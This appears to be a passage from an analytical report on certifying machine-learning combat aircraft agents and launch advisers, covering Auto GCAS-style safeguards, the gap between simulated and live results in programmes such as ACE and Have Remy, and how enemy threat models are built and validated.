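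In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as his instructor shouted at him over the radio for the third time. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

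Auto GCAS shows that a simple function can protect an aircraft from a controller that nobody can verify, in this case a human pilot. But pilots try hard to stay away from the ground and seldom need the system. An agent that learned to dodge missiles at low level might trigger it on every flight, and the system's record with human pilots provides little evidence of how well it would work when used that often.

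### Errors in the safeguard itself

A safeguard's guarantee covers only the aircraft its model describes. In the altitude example, suppose the jet is at the edge of the safe set but is carrying heavy weapons and can accelerate upward at only 16 m/s² instead of 20. It needs about 312 metres to level off and sinks some 60 metres below the floor. If the controls also take half a second to respond, it loses another 50 metres. Engineers can add margins for such errors, or require the condition on *h* to hold for every disturbance up to a stated size. Either way, they need flight data to find out how large the errors can be.

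Sensors can fail too. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain map, as AFRL notes, and an enemy may be able to jam GPS. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS must not act when a system it depends on has failed, since it might otherwise roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. A human pilot who loses the safeguard can keep flying without it, but a learned agent whose approval depends on the safeguard would have to disengage, possibly in the middle of a fight.

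The safeguard's corrections also pass through the rest of the flight-control system before they reach the control surfaces. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traces the April 2026 crash of an uncrewed combat aircraft to its newly designed autopilot. A fault in that part of the system could defeat both the agent and the safeguard.

### Interventions in the middle of a fight

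Flying close to the limits is an advantage in combat, but that is also where a safeguard is most likely to interfere. If a safety trip disconnects the agent during a dogfight, the agent has effectively lost. Even a brief recovery could put it at a disadvantage, because rolling level and pulling up is predictable. An opponent who knew the altitude floor could lead the agent down to it and wait for the recovery.

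The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its aims, in order, as doing no harm, not interfering and preventing collisions. For a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Engineers used the results to decide that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can select smaller margins for low flying or turn the system off. One pilot thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off.

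A safeguard can also block the right move. Guardrails, with its lower limit of 0.2 g, would have prevented the negative-g push that one *Have Remy* agent made. Preventing the push would have been more comfortable for the crew, but it would also have lost the jet if the push was the only way to dodge the missile.

Developers can reduce the conflict by training the agent with the safeguard switched on, so it learns tactics that work within the limits. Hobbs and colleagues say researchers are still working out the best way to do this. Training this way would also weaken one of the main attractions of certifying the safeguard, because a later change to the safeguard's margins could spoil the agent's tactics and require retraining.

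### Bad advice inside the envelope

Suppose an agent turns the wrong way and flies level at 3 g into the path of a missile. The safeguard does nothing, because the jet is well above the ground and within its load limits. A safeguard of this kind is even less useful for the Brazilian kill-probability program, which issues no flight commands. If the program displays to the pilot an 80 per cent chance of success for a shot when the true figure is 20 per cent, checking height and g will not reveal the error.

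Engineers could try to define a safe set for missiles, with *h* as the predicted miss distance minus the distance at which the warhead is lethal. The safeguard would then need data on where the missile is and how hard it can turn. If engineers underestimate its turning ability, the guarantee no longer holds. If they allow for the most agile missile imaginable, the safe set may shrink to almost nothing, and the safeguard will override the agent constantly. Either way, the safeguard depends on the same uncertain threat model that made the simulated engagements weak evidence.

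### What simulation still has to support

With a good safeguard, simulation doesn't have to show that an assistant that flies the aircraft will almost never command a dive into the ground, an excessive pull or a turn into forbidden airspace. Under Britain's RA 5812, simulated runs of the assistant would then have less influence on the airworthiness decision, and the authority could accept less validation of them.

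Certification would rely more on simulated tests of the safeguard. This is a better use of simulation because the tests mostly concern the physics of the aircraft, which engineers can check in flight. Testers can start the simulated jet in thousands of awkward positions and search for the commands most likely to break the safeguard, without needing to know how an enemy would behave.

Testers would still need some evidence about the agent itself, and Hobbs and colleagues say that a safeguard should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the ground collisions that kill F-16 pilots. If a safeguard caught the same share of an agent's fatal dives, and the limit were one crash in a million hours, the agent could start such a dive no more than once in 20,000 hours. To show this, testers would need about 60,000 hours without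 such a dive, instead of the three million crash-free hours needed without a safeguard. That is still far more flying than any test programme has done, so much of the evidence would have to come from simulation. These figures also depend on the agent's dives being no harder to catch than a human's.

The safeguard is almost no help to the operational tester, because whether the agent survives missiles, whether its advice is right and how often the safeguard spoils a winning position all depend on the learned tactics and on the enemy. *Have Remy* tested a different kind of monitor that may help a little. It measured how closely the agents' behaviour in flight matched their behaviour in simulation, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Such a monitor could warn a crew that the simulated evidence no longer applies, but only after the agent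 has begun to behave differently.

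## Does behaviour learned in simulation carry over to the aircraft?

Developers usually say that an agent has transferred when it flies the real aircraft well enough to be useful. An official deciding on certification credit needs to know something narrower, which is whether the simulator predicted what happened in the air. For any measure of success, such as the share of fights won,

gap = success rate in simulation − success rate in flight

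Developers would say that an agent has transferred well if it wins 90 per cent of its simulated fights and 70 per cent of its real ones. But an official who relied on the simulator would have expected 10 losses in every 100 real fights and got 30. Learned agents have now flown several real fighters, so developers have a good deal of evidence for transfer by their standard. Very little of that evidence includes success rates for both simulation and flight, which an official would need to calculate the difference.

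### Where the gap comes from

The forces on a simulated aircraft depend on coefficients that engineers have to measure, and the measurements can be poor. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, describe a neural network that steers a 2.9-kilogram propeller aircraft at other drones. They made three flights to measure how the aircraft responds. One coefficient, for how steeply lift increases with the wing's angle to the airflow, was 1.34 on the first flight and 3.11 and 2.85 on the later two. The first flight relied on the autopilot's estimate of that angle, while the later two carried a wind vane to measure it. Engineers know the F-16 far better than this aircraft, but their F-16 models are also least reliable near the limits of flight, where dogfights happen.

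Delays are another source of difference between simulation and flight. The drone's network learned from readings that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, but the onboard programs in early flights supplied only 10 to 20 a second. Matching the two rates was one of the changes that made the network work in the air. Delay matters more in a fighter, because two jets approaching each other at 1,200 miles per hour get about 176 feet closer in a tenth of a second.

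Even the choice of processor can change the result of a simulated dogfight. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) reports that one network gave slightly different outputs on two kinds of graphics chip. The differences were around 0.000001, but the network issued 50 commands per simulated second, and the errors sometimes grew until a win became a loss. The engineers responded by cutting off the later decimal places of the network's inputs and outputs. A test of whether a simulator reproduces a particular dogfight could therefore fail because of a rounding difference. To validate the simulator, testers need to compare the spread of outcomes over many fights, which is difficult because live flying provides few of them.

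Sensors also add errors. A simulator can give an agent the opponent's exact position, but a real aircraft has to find the opponent with a radar or camera. The drone's camera lost its target for more than a second at a time, and on one run it locked on to a bird or another aircraft. The training had included missed detections but no false ones.

An agent can also behave in the air exactly as it did in simulation and still be unacceptable to a crew. The drone's network swung the rudder from side to side in both simulation and flight, and van Hamersveld and colleagues tested several explanations without finding the cause. The drone had no crew, but in a fighter the same movement would shake the crew and spoil the aim of the gun. The negative-g push that left the *Have Remy* crew floating out of their seats is a similar case, because no crew feels that force in simulation.

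Engineers can partly separate these causes by replaying recorded flight data. They can feed the recorded control commands into the simulator. If the simulated aircraft drifts from the recorded path, the likely cause is the flight model, the actuators or the wind. They can also feed the recorded sensor readings to the agent on the ground. If it issues different commands from those it issued in flight, the fault is in the computing. If both replays match the flight but the engagement still went differently from the simulated one, the difference probably came from the sensors or the opponent.

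### The 2020 trials and what the agents knew

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which DARPA began in 2019, is the best-documented attempt to transfer dogfighting skills learned in simulation to a real fighter. It opened with the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, in which agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s. Heron Systems' agent won the tournament and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator by five fights to none. Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up, also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

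Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory, built the simulator. According to Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, the simulator gave each agent its own position, speed, attitude and fuel, and its opponent's position, velocity, attitude, rate of rotation and remaining health. This information had no sensor error and was available wherever the opponent was. A pilot in a real dogfight has to keep the other aircraft in sight, often by looking back over a shoulder under heavy g, and judge its speed by eye.

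The gun was just as idealised. No bullets flew. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, 2 degrees wide, extending from the agent's nose. With *d* as the distance in feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500

so a jet did two and a half times as much damage per second at 500 feet as at 2,000. Lockheed Martin's agent learned to take aggressive shots from head on and from the side. According to Defense News, the agents of 2020 had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

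The 5–0 scores show that reinforcement learning agents could beat good pilots at this game. It is unknown how much of the margin came from better flying and how much from perfect knowledge of the opponent, because nobody ran the match with the agents limited to the information a cockpit provides.

### Air Combat Evolution in the air

DARPA skipped a planned stage of tests on smaller aircraft and went straight to the X-62A in December 2022, with agents from Shield AI, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Johns Hopkins APL. The Aviationist reports that ACE and a separate Air Force programme together made 12 flights in just over two weeks. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, said that the team had no major problems but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based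 results", as he had expected.

He did not say how large the differences were. The flights tested the agents with real air, controls and delays, but an agent does not need a sensor to find a simulated opponent. Moving from simulation to flight may also have been easier in the X-62A than it would be in an ordinary fighter, because the X-62A's control system can imitate other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory says it imitated an F-16 in these tests, so agents trained on a model of the F-16 were flying a jet whose computers helped it behave like one.

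ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and over those flights the team changed 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight. The total probably covers much more than the agents, since Johns Hopkins APL describes coordinating changes to the agents, the control laws, the network and the other software aboard. Retraining a neural network, meanwhile, may change all its learned numbers without altering a line of code. Still, the changes do mean that the agents of September 2023 had been corrected repeatedly during the flight tests. The flights are therefore good evidence for the method of flying, fixing and flying again, but weaker evidence that an agent fresh from the simulator would behave as the simulator predicts. An official would have to believe the latter before accepting simulated runs in place of live ones.

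Over two weeks in September 2023, the X-62A fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks, some starting nose to nose, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Defense News reports that two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor its systems and switch between agents. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports, citing a DARPA video, that the aircraft never broke the human norms for safe flight. By then the team had written safety rules into the software, and the jet had safety trips as a backup, so the clean record can't be credited to the learned behaviour alone.

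Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that during early flights, pilots found that the company's agent closed in too fast for a gun shot. An attacker 3,000 feet behind its target and closing at 500 feet per second has four seconds to aim before it reaches the tests' minimum separation of 1,000 feet. At 100 feet per second, it has 20. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. Shield AI does not publish the rule, but suppose it limited the closing speed per second to a tenth of the distance to the target. The jet would then close at 300 feet per second from 3,000 feet, slow to 100 by the time it reached 1,000, and have about 11 seconds to aim.

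Shield AI says precision and safety improved immediately but gives no figures. The episode also shows that a good score in simulation can guarantee little. The company expected its agents to kill the opponent in more than 90 per cent of offensive fights, and to die in fewer than 10 per cent of defensive ones, before they were ready for live flight. If the agent met those targets, it did so with a fault that pilots noticed early in the live flying. The 2020 scoring had encouraged similar behaviour by awarding the most damage at 500 to 1,000 feet, a range the live rules prohibited.

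DARPA and the Air Force have not released the results of the dogfights. Officials cited national security, and Hefron argued that asking who won missed much of what the tests had accomplished. His argument is reasonable, because the stated purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. Some fights also started with the X-62A at a disadvantage, so a single win rate would depend heavily on the mix of starting positions. But outsiders need to know the gap between simulated and live performance, and they cannot calculate it without the live results, which someone inside the programme may have.

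The flights also did not change the rules. In April 2024 Col. James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes a flight a month later in which Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while an agent pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. Permission for a supervised experiment, even with the Secretary aboard, was evidently much easier to get than certification. More than two years later, the American operational-test manual still excludes reinforcement learning from its procedures for AI.

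### Later flights on fighters

Lockheed Martin said in February 2026 that the hundred or so test points of *Have Remy* had demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer" of its missile-evasion agents. The Aviationist's account, which draws on the company's release, contains no success rate, in simulation or in flight. *Have Remy* did at least have the right instrument for the job, in its monitors comparing flight with simulation. At each test point, such a monitor could give an official a prediction and a result to compare. A record of where the two diverged would be worth more for certification than the statement that transfer was robust, because credit has to stop at the conditions in which the simulator stops being right. (Lockheed Martin also fed what it learned in flight back into its simulator, which makes those flights less useful as an independent check.)

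A second Test Pilot School project with Skunk Works, *Have Heat*, addressed the sensors. In April 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared search-and-track pod, which finds aircraft by their heat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents used the pod's data to make 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a real T-38 trainer, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). This is an advance on 2020, when the simulator gave the agents the target's location. An intercept is easier than a fight, however, because the agent only has to reach a good position on the target, not beat it.

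Helsing's Centaur flew the Gripen E over the Baltic in 2025 in tests of combat beyond visual range. At such distances, an error of a few feet in the flight path hardly matters, and much more depends on the sensors' picture of the enemy and the reach of the missiles. Helsing reports that the software, trained largely by fighting itself, could steer a front-line fighter through such an engagement with a safety pilot watching, which is evidence that control learned in simulation carries over to the aircraft. Centaur's cues to fire are much harder to assess, because a cue against a crewed aircraft can only be scored with a simulated missile. An error in the missile model would affect both the training and the score.

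DARPA's current programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is also moving towards fights beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. It will use the converted F-16s mentioned earlier. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the jets began flying in June 2026 and handed control to an agent about a month later, with pilots in the cockpit to monitor it. DARPA says the conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged. These aircraft are much closer than the X-62A to what a squadron flies, so they should be a fairer test of transfer. There are also several of them, so engineers could see whether an agent that works on one airframe works on another.

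AIR also aims to make its models more predictive, which is closer to what officials need than another demonstration. The first flights show only that the equipment works and that an agent can fly the jet. Valpiani, who by July 2026 was a brigadier general finishing a term as AIR's manager, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of a modern war and whether it could be trusted there.

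### A small aircraft with published results

The drone that van Hamersveld and colleagues tested is very different from a fighter, but they published what the fighter programmes withheld. They started with virtual targets. The onboard computer calculated where an object at chosen coordinates would appear in the camera's view and passed that to the network, so the team could test the steering without depending on the camera. The drone flew through a stationary virtual target on five of six attempts. Against one moving at 8 metres per second, it came within 3 metres, which counted as an interception, on four of eight attempts.

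They then flew against a real drone whose pilot was trying to get away, and counted three interceptions in six attempts. Even these three need careful interpretation, because the pilots broke off each successful attack to avoid a collision. The target's flight log also failed, so the team had to estimate the distances from video, at 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. The aircraft probably came closer than the images show, but the standard for success was looser in the live flights than in simulation.

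In simulation, the same network intercepted 83 per cent of targets when it approached from behind, 58 per cent head on and 47 per cent at an angle of 45 degrees. In flight, it succeeded in three of six attempts, which is compatible at the 95 per cent level with a true success rate anywhere between about 12 and 88 per cent. All the simulated figures fall inside that range, and so would figures from a much less accurate simulator. The flights show that the network can intercept targets outside simulation, but they are too few to show whether the simulator accurately predicts its success rate.

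The team trained more than 120 networks and reports on the one that succeeded in flight. This is sensible for developers, who need only one good network. An official would also want to know how many of the networks that looked good in simulation would have flown well, but the study was not designed to measure that.

After the flights, the team discovered a mistake in the training simulator. Its equations confused a frame of reference fixed to the ground with one fixed to the aircraft, which made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The network had flown successfully anyway, and van Hamersveld and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of its robustness. For certification it is also a warning, because it shows that an agent can fly successfully even when its simulator gets something as basic as a turn wrong. A successful flight is evidence about the agent, but to assess the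 simulator, officials need to compare its predictions with the flight.

### Domain randomisation

Part of the reason the network survived that mistake is probably the way it was trained. In domain randomisation, developers accept that they don't know the real aircraft exactly and train the agent on many slightly different ones. At the start of each run, the computer draws a new set of values, ξ, for things like weight, lift, drag and wind. Training then looks for the policy with the best average result over all of them:

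π* = arg max E over ξ of [ E ( Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | ξ ) ]

Training on many simulated aircraft with varied properties favours behaviour that works on all of them, because a policy that exploits a quirk of one does badly on the others. If the real aircraft resembles some of the simulated ones, the agent should cope with it too. *Have Remy* used randomised simulations for this reason. The drone team varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30 per cent instead of using a more accurate flight model.

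The method only helps if the range includes the true value. Suppose the drone team had centred the lift coefficient on 2.85, the value from its third flight. A spread of 30 per cent would reach down to about 2.0, so if the first flight's 1.34 had been right, no training run would have matched the real aircraft's lift coefficient. Developers also can't randomise a problem they haven't anticipated, such as the bird.

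An agent's average score reveals little about how it handles rare combinations of simulated properties. If six properties vary independently, all six fall in the worst tenth of their ranges in only one run in a million. An agent could crash every time that happened and its average would barely change. Developers can search for such combinations deliberately, but then they are no longer relying on randomisation.

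Randomisation can also reduce performance. An agent that must handle both a sluggish aircraft and a nimble one may fly both cautiously. van Hamersveld and colleagues took their figure of 30 per cent variation from earlier work, and say that so much variation degrades performance and may not have been necessary. In a fighter, such caution could lose the fight, so an air force would have a reason to narrow the range. Narrowing it requires the kind of measurement that randomisation was supposed to make unnecessary.

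Changing a simulator's parameters does not change its equations, so any errors in them remain. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes a system that can expose an agent to several simulators so that it cannot depend on the peculiarities of one. This protects against some errors in the equations, but not those that all the simulators share.

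An official could give credit for simulation runs that randomly vary the flight model, as evidence that small errors in the model are unlikely to matter. Flight data would need to support the range of variation, since a claim that the agent works on every aircraft within 30 per cent of the model is useful only if the real aircraft falls within that range.

### Leaving the stick to conventional software

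Another way to narrow the gap is to give the learned software less to do. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a simulator for combat beyond visual range in which the agent chooses only changes of heading, height and speed, and whether to fire. A conventional flight controller, tuned for the aircraft, works out how to move the control surfaces and throttle.

An agent trained only on a simulated F-16 then commanded four other aircraft types without further training. Each figure below comes from 960 simulated fights against the same rule-based opponent.

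| Aircraft | Wins with its own controller settings | Wins with the F-16's settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| Mean | 45.5% | 13.2% |

Both columns use the same tactics. The F-22 won four fights in five when the controller suited the aircraft and none when it did not. So an agent's tactics can be sound and still fail completely because of the controller, which engineers could fix by ordinary means in this case. Training on all five types, including the F-16, raised the average across the five from 47 to 55 per cent, as expected from domain randomisation, but the F-22 still won almost no fights with the F-16's settings.

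This arrangement is appealing for certification because engineers could assure the controller by established methods and validate the flight model against it, and the learned part would depend less on fine details of the aerodynamics. But the whole test, including the move from one aircraft to another, took place in simulation. All five aircraft came from the same library of flight models and shared simplified missiles and sensors. The result shows that tactics can survive a change of aircraft when everything else stays the same, but a flight test would change more than the aircraft. Sun and Tan say that their simulator is meant for research and is not of certification grade, and they could recover only the aggregate results of this experiment.

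However, an agent restricted to changes of heading, height and speed probably could not have found the inverted, negative-g escapes of *Have Remy*, and it might lose a close dogfight to an agent with full control.

### What this means for assistants that only advise

Nearly all the flight evidence comes from agents that fly the aircraft. An AI adviser is in much the same position as the agent in BVR Sim, except that a human pilot takes the place of the flight controller. Each source of the gap between simulation and flight takes a different form for an adviser.

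| Source of the gap | Agent that flies | Assistant that only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Aerodynamics | Handling of its own aircraft near the limits | Performance of the missile and the target |
| Delays | Computers and control surfaces | The pilot's reaction time |
| Sensor error | A wrong manoeuvre | Wrong advice or a wrong percentage |
| Crew | Manoeuvres that alarm or injure | Advice that pilots misread, ignore or trust too much |

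ACE and *Have Remy* succeeded with real aerodynamics and actuators, but an adviser mostly does not face that problem, so their success is of little use to its developer. *Have Heat* is more relevant because it used a real sensor. Suppose the Brazilian program's kill probability falls from 80 to 40 per cent as the target's distance grows from 30 to 40 kilometres. An error of 2 kilometres in the measured distance would then shift the displayed figure by 8 points, however good the program is. A pilot could not easily detect this error from the display.

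The human pilot is also harder to model than a flight controller. As with ACAS X, the simulation depends on assumptions about how pilots respond to advice. In ACE experiments, test pilots flew L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses, so that researchers could look for signs of whether they trusted the software. The experiments studied trust in an agent that does the dogfighting while the pilot manages the wider battle. That is not quite the same as trust in a recommendation, but the same methods would work for studying both.

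Advisers have a large advantage because an air force can run one silently on ordinary training flights, recording its recommendations without showing them to the pilot. This puts nobody at risk, needs no special aircraft, and would quickly show whether real sensor data fall outside the range the program was trained on. It would not show whether the advice was right. Even after thousands of hours, a squadron might not know whether shots rated at 70 per cent would succeed 70 per cent of the time, because no one would have fired. Checking that requires live missiles and target drones, and even 100 firings in situations the program rated at 70 per cent would measure the true rate only to within about 9 points.

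## Can a simulated enemy stand for a real one?

A launch adviser's percentages are meant to apply to enemy crews who decide for themselves when to turn, unlike a target drone, which turns when a test controller tells it to. The crews may also be jamming the missile as they turn. The adviser's training represents them only through synthetic threat data, which combine the physics of enemy equipment, its electronic behaviour and the tactics of its crews. The evidence for each of these is very different.

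### Physics, electronics and tactics

| | What testers can measure | What rests on intelligence estimates | What nobody can know before a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of missiles and radars | Weight, thrust and drag of a captured or purchased example; radar signals recorded from a distance | The same quantities when no example is available | Whether the weapons fired in the war match the example |
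| Behaviour under jamming | How captured equipment, or a good copy, responds to known jamming | How newer software processes signals | Modes the enemy has never used where others could record them |
| Tactics of crews | Manoeuvres observed in exercises and past wars | Doctrine, standard of training, rules for firing and retreating | What crews do under fire, and how they change after meeting the assistant |

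An enemy missile's physical performance is easier to estimate than its software's behavior because physics sets limits. A missile can't carry more fuel than fits inside its body, so even a poor estimate of its range has an upper bound. Software has no comparable limit. Two missiles that look identical can respond differently to the same jamming, and an update can change the response overnight. Air forces also have good reason to hide some radar and jamming modes in peacetime.

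Jammers that learn are even harder to model because their behaviour can change between engagements. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes work on such models in fiscal year 2025, including research across 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare.

How much each kind of evidence matters depends on the assistant. A missile-evasion agent needs an accurate model of the enemy's missile. A launch adviser predicts the performance of its own side's missile, which the air force can take apart and test-fire. The main uncertainties in that prediction are when and how hard the target will turn, and how the target's jammer will affect the missile's seeker.

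### Building and checking a threat model

TETRA, which DOT&E has run jointly with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) since 2000, helps obtain foreign equipment for testing. Its analysts also help assess foreign weapons from secret intelligence, open sources and industry data, and engineers use those assessments to build computer models and physical stand-ins. Some of these are emulators, which reproduce a threat's signals and react to jamming. In fiscal 2025, TETRA completed more than 50 detailed reactive models and took part in 14 validation efforts, including ones for the F-35 and the B-21 bomber.

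Test ranges also use emulators to represent enemy air defences. The F-35's flight trials used Radar Signal Emulators. DOT&E explained in its 2019 article on the aircraft that these work with other range equipment to imitate how an air-defence system detects a jet, tracks it and engages it with missiles. Testers can reprogram the emulators as intelligence about the real radars improves.

DoDI 5000.61 (DoD, 2024) makes the director of DIA the final authority on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. The services have that authority only for models of their own forces. A company that simulates both its assistant and the enemy therefore can't be the final judge of whether its simulated enemy is accurate, at least when the Pentagon relies on the results. According to DOT&E's *Threat Representation*, an undated guide for test planners, each service must also compare its stand-ins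 with the actual threat, and DOT&E approves their use through the test plan. For space systems, the guide's order of preference is the real threat system, an accredited surrogate, an accredited simulation and, as a last resort, "white cards", which the people running a test use to tell the crew what has happened to them.

These checks are only as good as the reference the model is compared with. If analysts have a captured seeker, they can jam the seeker and the model in the same way and see whether both lose the target. If they don't, the best reference may be the intelligence assessment that engineers used to build the model. Agreement then shows only that the engineers followed the assessment, which may itself be wrong.

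### What official reviewers have found

The best-documented failure of validation comes from missile defence. In December 2019, GAO's *Missile Defense* reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had not validated any of the threat models that the US Missile Defense Agency (MDA) had built since 2004, although Pentagon policy generally required it. MDA needed more detail than the intelligence organisations' models contained, and sooner than they could provide it. In 2018 alone, it asked for data on 119 foreign missiles. Intelligence officials said they could not validate MDA's models because they knew too little about how it built and used them.

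They also worried about the engineering judgments the agency used to fill gaps. A wrong guess could make the defences perform well or badly in a simulation for reasons unrelated to the real missile. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, said in a 2008 article cited by GAO that modellers could come under pressure to tailor the simulated threat to what the current design could defeat. A company training a combat assistant would have a similar incentive, since a slower simulated missile means a higher survival rate.

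The independent test agency could certify only some of the threat models in one recent ground test, though in other tests it traced the models to intelligence assessments. GAO has since marked its recommendation on validation as implemented. The Missile Defense Agency and the intelligence organisations signed an agreement in May 2022 and now have a permanent joint modelling programme. These changes fix the validation process, but each new model still has to go through it.

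Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*, reports the chief tester's warning that the Missile Defense Agency had struggled to keep pace with more sophisticated missiles, electronic warfare and countermeasures. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from its report for fiscal 2025, states that comparable rivals develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated, detailed models of them. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two intelligence-validated threat models available for their operational tests. These examples come from missile defence and ships, but the same intelligence organisations also supply threat data for fighter combat.

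A laboratory in Florida writes the data files that help the F-35 recognise enemy radars, and tests them by feeding simulated radar signals to the jet's sensors. A 2014 study by the F-35 programme recommended 16 to 20 high-quality signal channels for each of the laboratory's test lines. In 2019, each line went from three channels to eight, which DOT&E said was still too few to simulate several modern missile batteries along with the other radars that would surround them. An assistant that relied on the F-35's picture of the enemy would inherit any mistakes the laboratory missed.

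Training simulators have had weaker checks. In 2007, Graham and Cicero wrote that US Air Force combat units used more than 200 aircrew training devices, and that many had threat environments that nobody had validated for over six years, or ever. An air force that reused an old training simulator to test a combat assistant might be testing it against out-of-date enemies.

### The enemy in PoKER

PoKER, the Brazilian kill-probability program, shows how developers build a launch adviser's model of an enemy. Dantas and colleagues simulated 10 million missile launches, which took about 40 days on one computer. They spread the launches evenly across ranges of height, speed, angle and distance, then removed combinations a pilot would be very unlikely to choose, such as firing from 1,000 feet at a target at 45,000 feet.

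The simulated target waited 15 to 30 seconds before reacting, then turned by up to 180 degrees, pulling 1.5 to 5 g. Fighter pilots chose these ranges. To calculate the kill probability for a particular shot, the program assumes that the target tries to turn directly away from the shooter, with a random variation of about 5 per cent, after a delay that depends on which way the target was facing. An independent group of experts then judged whether the reactions in simulated engagements seemed realistic, a check known as face validation.

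Dantas and colleagues consider this a demanding opponent because it always tries to escape by the most direct route. But they acknowledge that a radar-warning receiver could prompt a crew to react immediately, and no target in the 10 million launches reacted in under 15 seconds. The team also left the target's g-load out of the final model's inputs because it was closely correlated with the angle of the turn. If intelligence later showed that an enemy's pilots pull harder, users could not enter the new figure into the model directly.

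Dantas and colleagues tested their best model, a neural network, on simulated launches that they had kept out of training. The network accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in kill probability, with an average error of 2.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that a fast network can replace a slow simulator in a cockpit. The test doesn't show whether real crews behave like the simulated ones, because its launches had the same slow-reacting targets as the training launches. Dantas and colleagues say the method needs further empirical validation. They suggest using data from real training launches to improve the simulated target's behaviour, and leave electronic warfare for later work.

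### What a few seconds can do to the advice

An invented example shows how much the reaction time can matter. A missile covers 40 kilometres in 50 seconds and is then too slow to hit anything. The target flies towards the shooter at 300 metres per second for *t* seconds, then reverses course and flies away at the same speed. If the turn takes no time, the target's distance from the launch point after 50 seconds is

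D − 300t + 300(50 − t) = D + 15,000 − 600t

where *D* is its distance in metres at launch. The missile catches the target if the result is no more than 40,000, so the pilot can fire successfully from any distance up to

D = 25,000 + 600t

Each second of delay by the target therefore adds 600 metres to the missile's useful range. The table assumes that reaction times are spread evenly over the stated interval and that every missile that catches its target destroys it. The adviser trained against targets that take 15 to 30 seconds to react.

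| Distance at launch | Adviser's figure (15–30 s) | True figure if crews take 10–25 s | True figure if crews take 5–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 km | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 34 km | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| 37 km | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 40 km | 33% | 0% | 0% |

If the air force tells its pilots to fire at 60 per cent or more, the adviser will recommend a shot from 37 kilometres, which always misses against the fastest crews. A real missile has no such sharp cut-off, so the figures would change less abruptly, but the error would be in the same direction.

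Harder turns have a similar effect. At 300 metres per second, a level U-turn takes about 20 seconds at 5 g and 14 seconds at 7 g. A crew that turns at 7 g has nearly 6 more seconds to fly away, which shortens the missile's useful range by about another 1.7 kilometres.

### Scripted opponents and self-play

PoKER's target only runs away. An assistant that fights through a whole engagement needs an opponent that also attacks, and developers usually write or train one.

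To write a scripted opponent, developers interview pilots, turn the answers into a description of how the enemy fights, and program that description as rules, such as "if a missile is approaching, turn away". Gorton and colleagues point out that important knowledge can get lost at each step. They also report that the scripted enemies in today's pilot training are so predictable that instructors have to control much of their behaviour by hand. Predictability is a bigger problem when the trainee is a learning program. If the script always retreats at 30 kilometres, an agent can learn to win by arriving at 31 with a height advantage, and may not learn how to fight an enemy who keeps coming. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan's agent fought the same rule-based opponent in every reported fight, so its win rates measure its performance only against that opponent.

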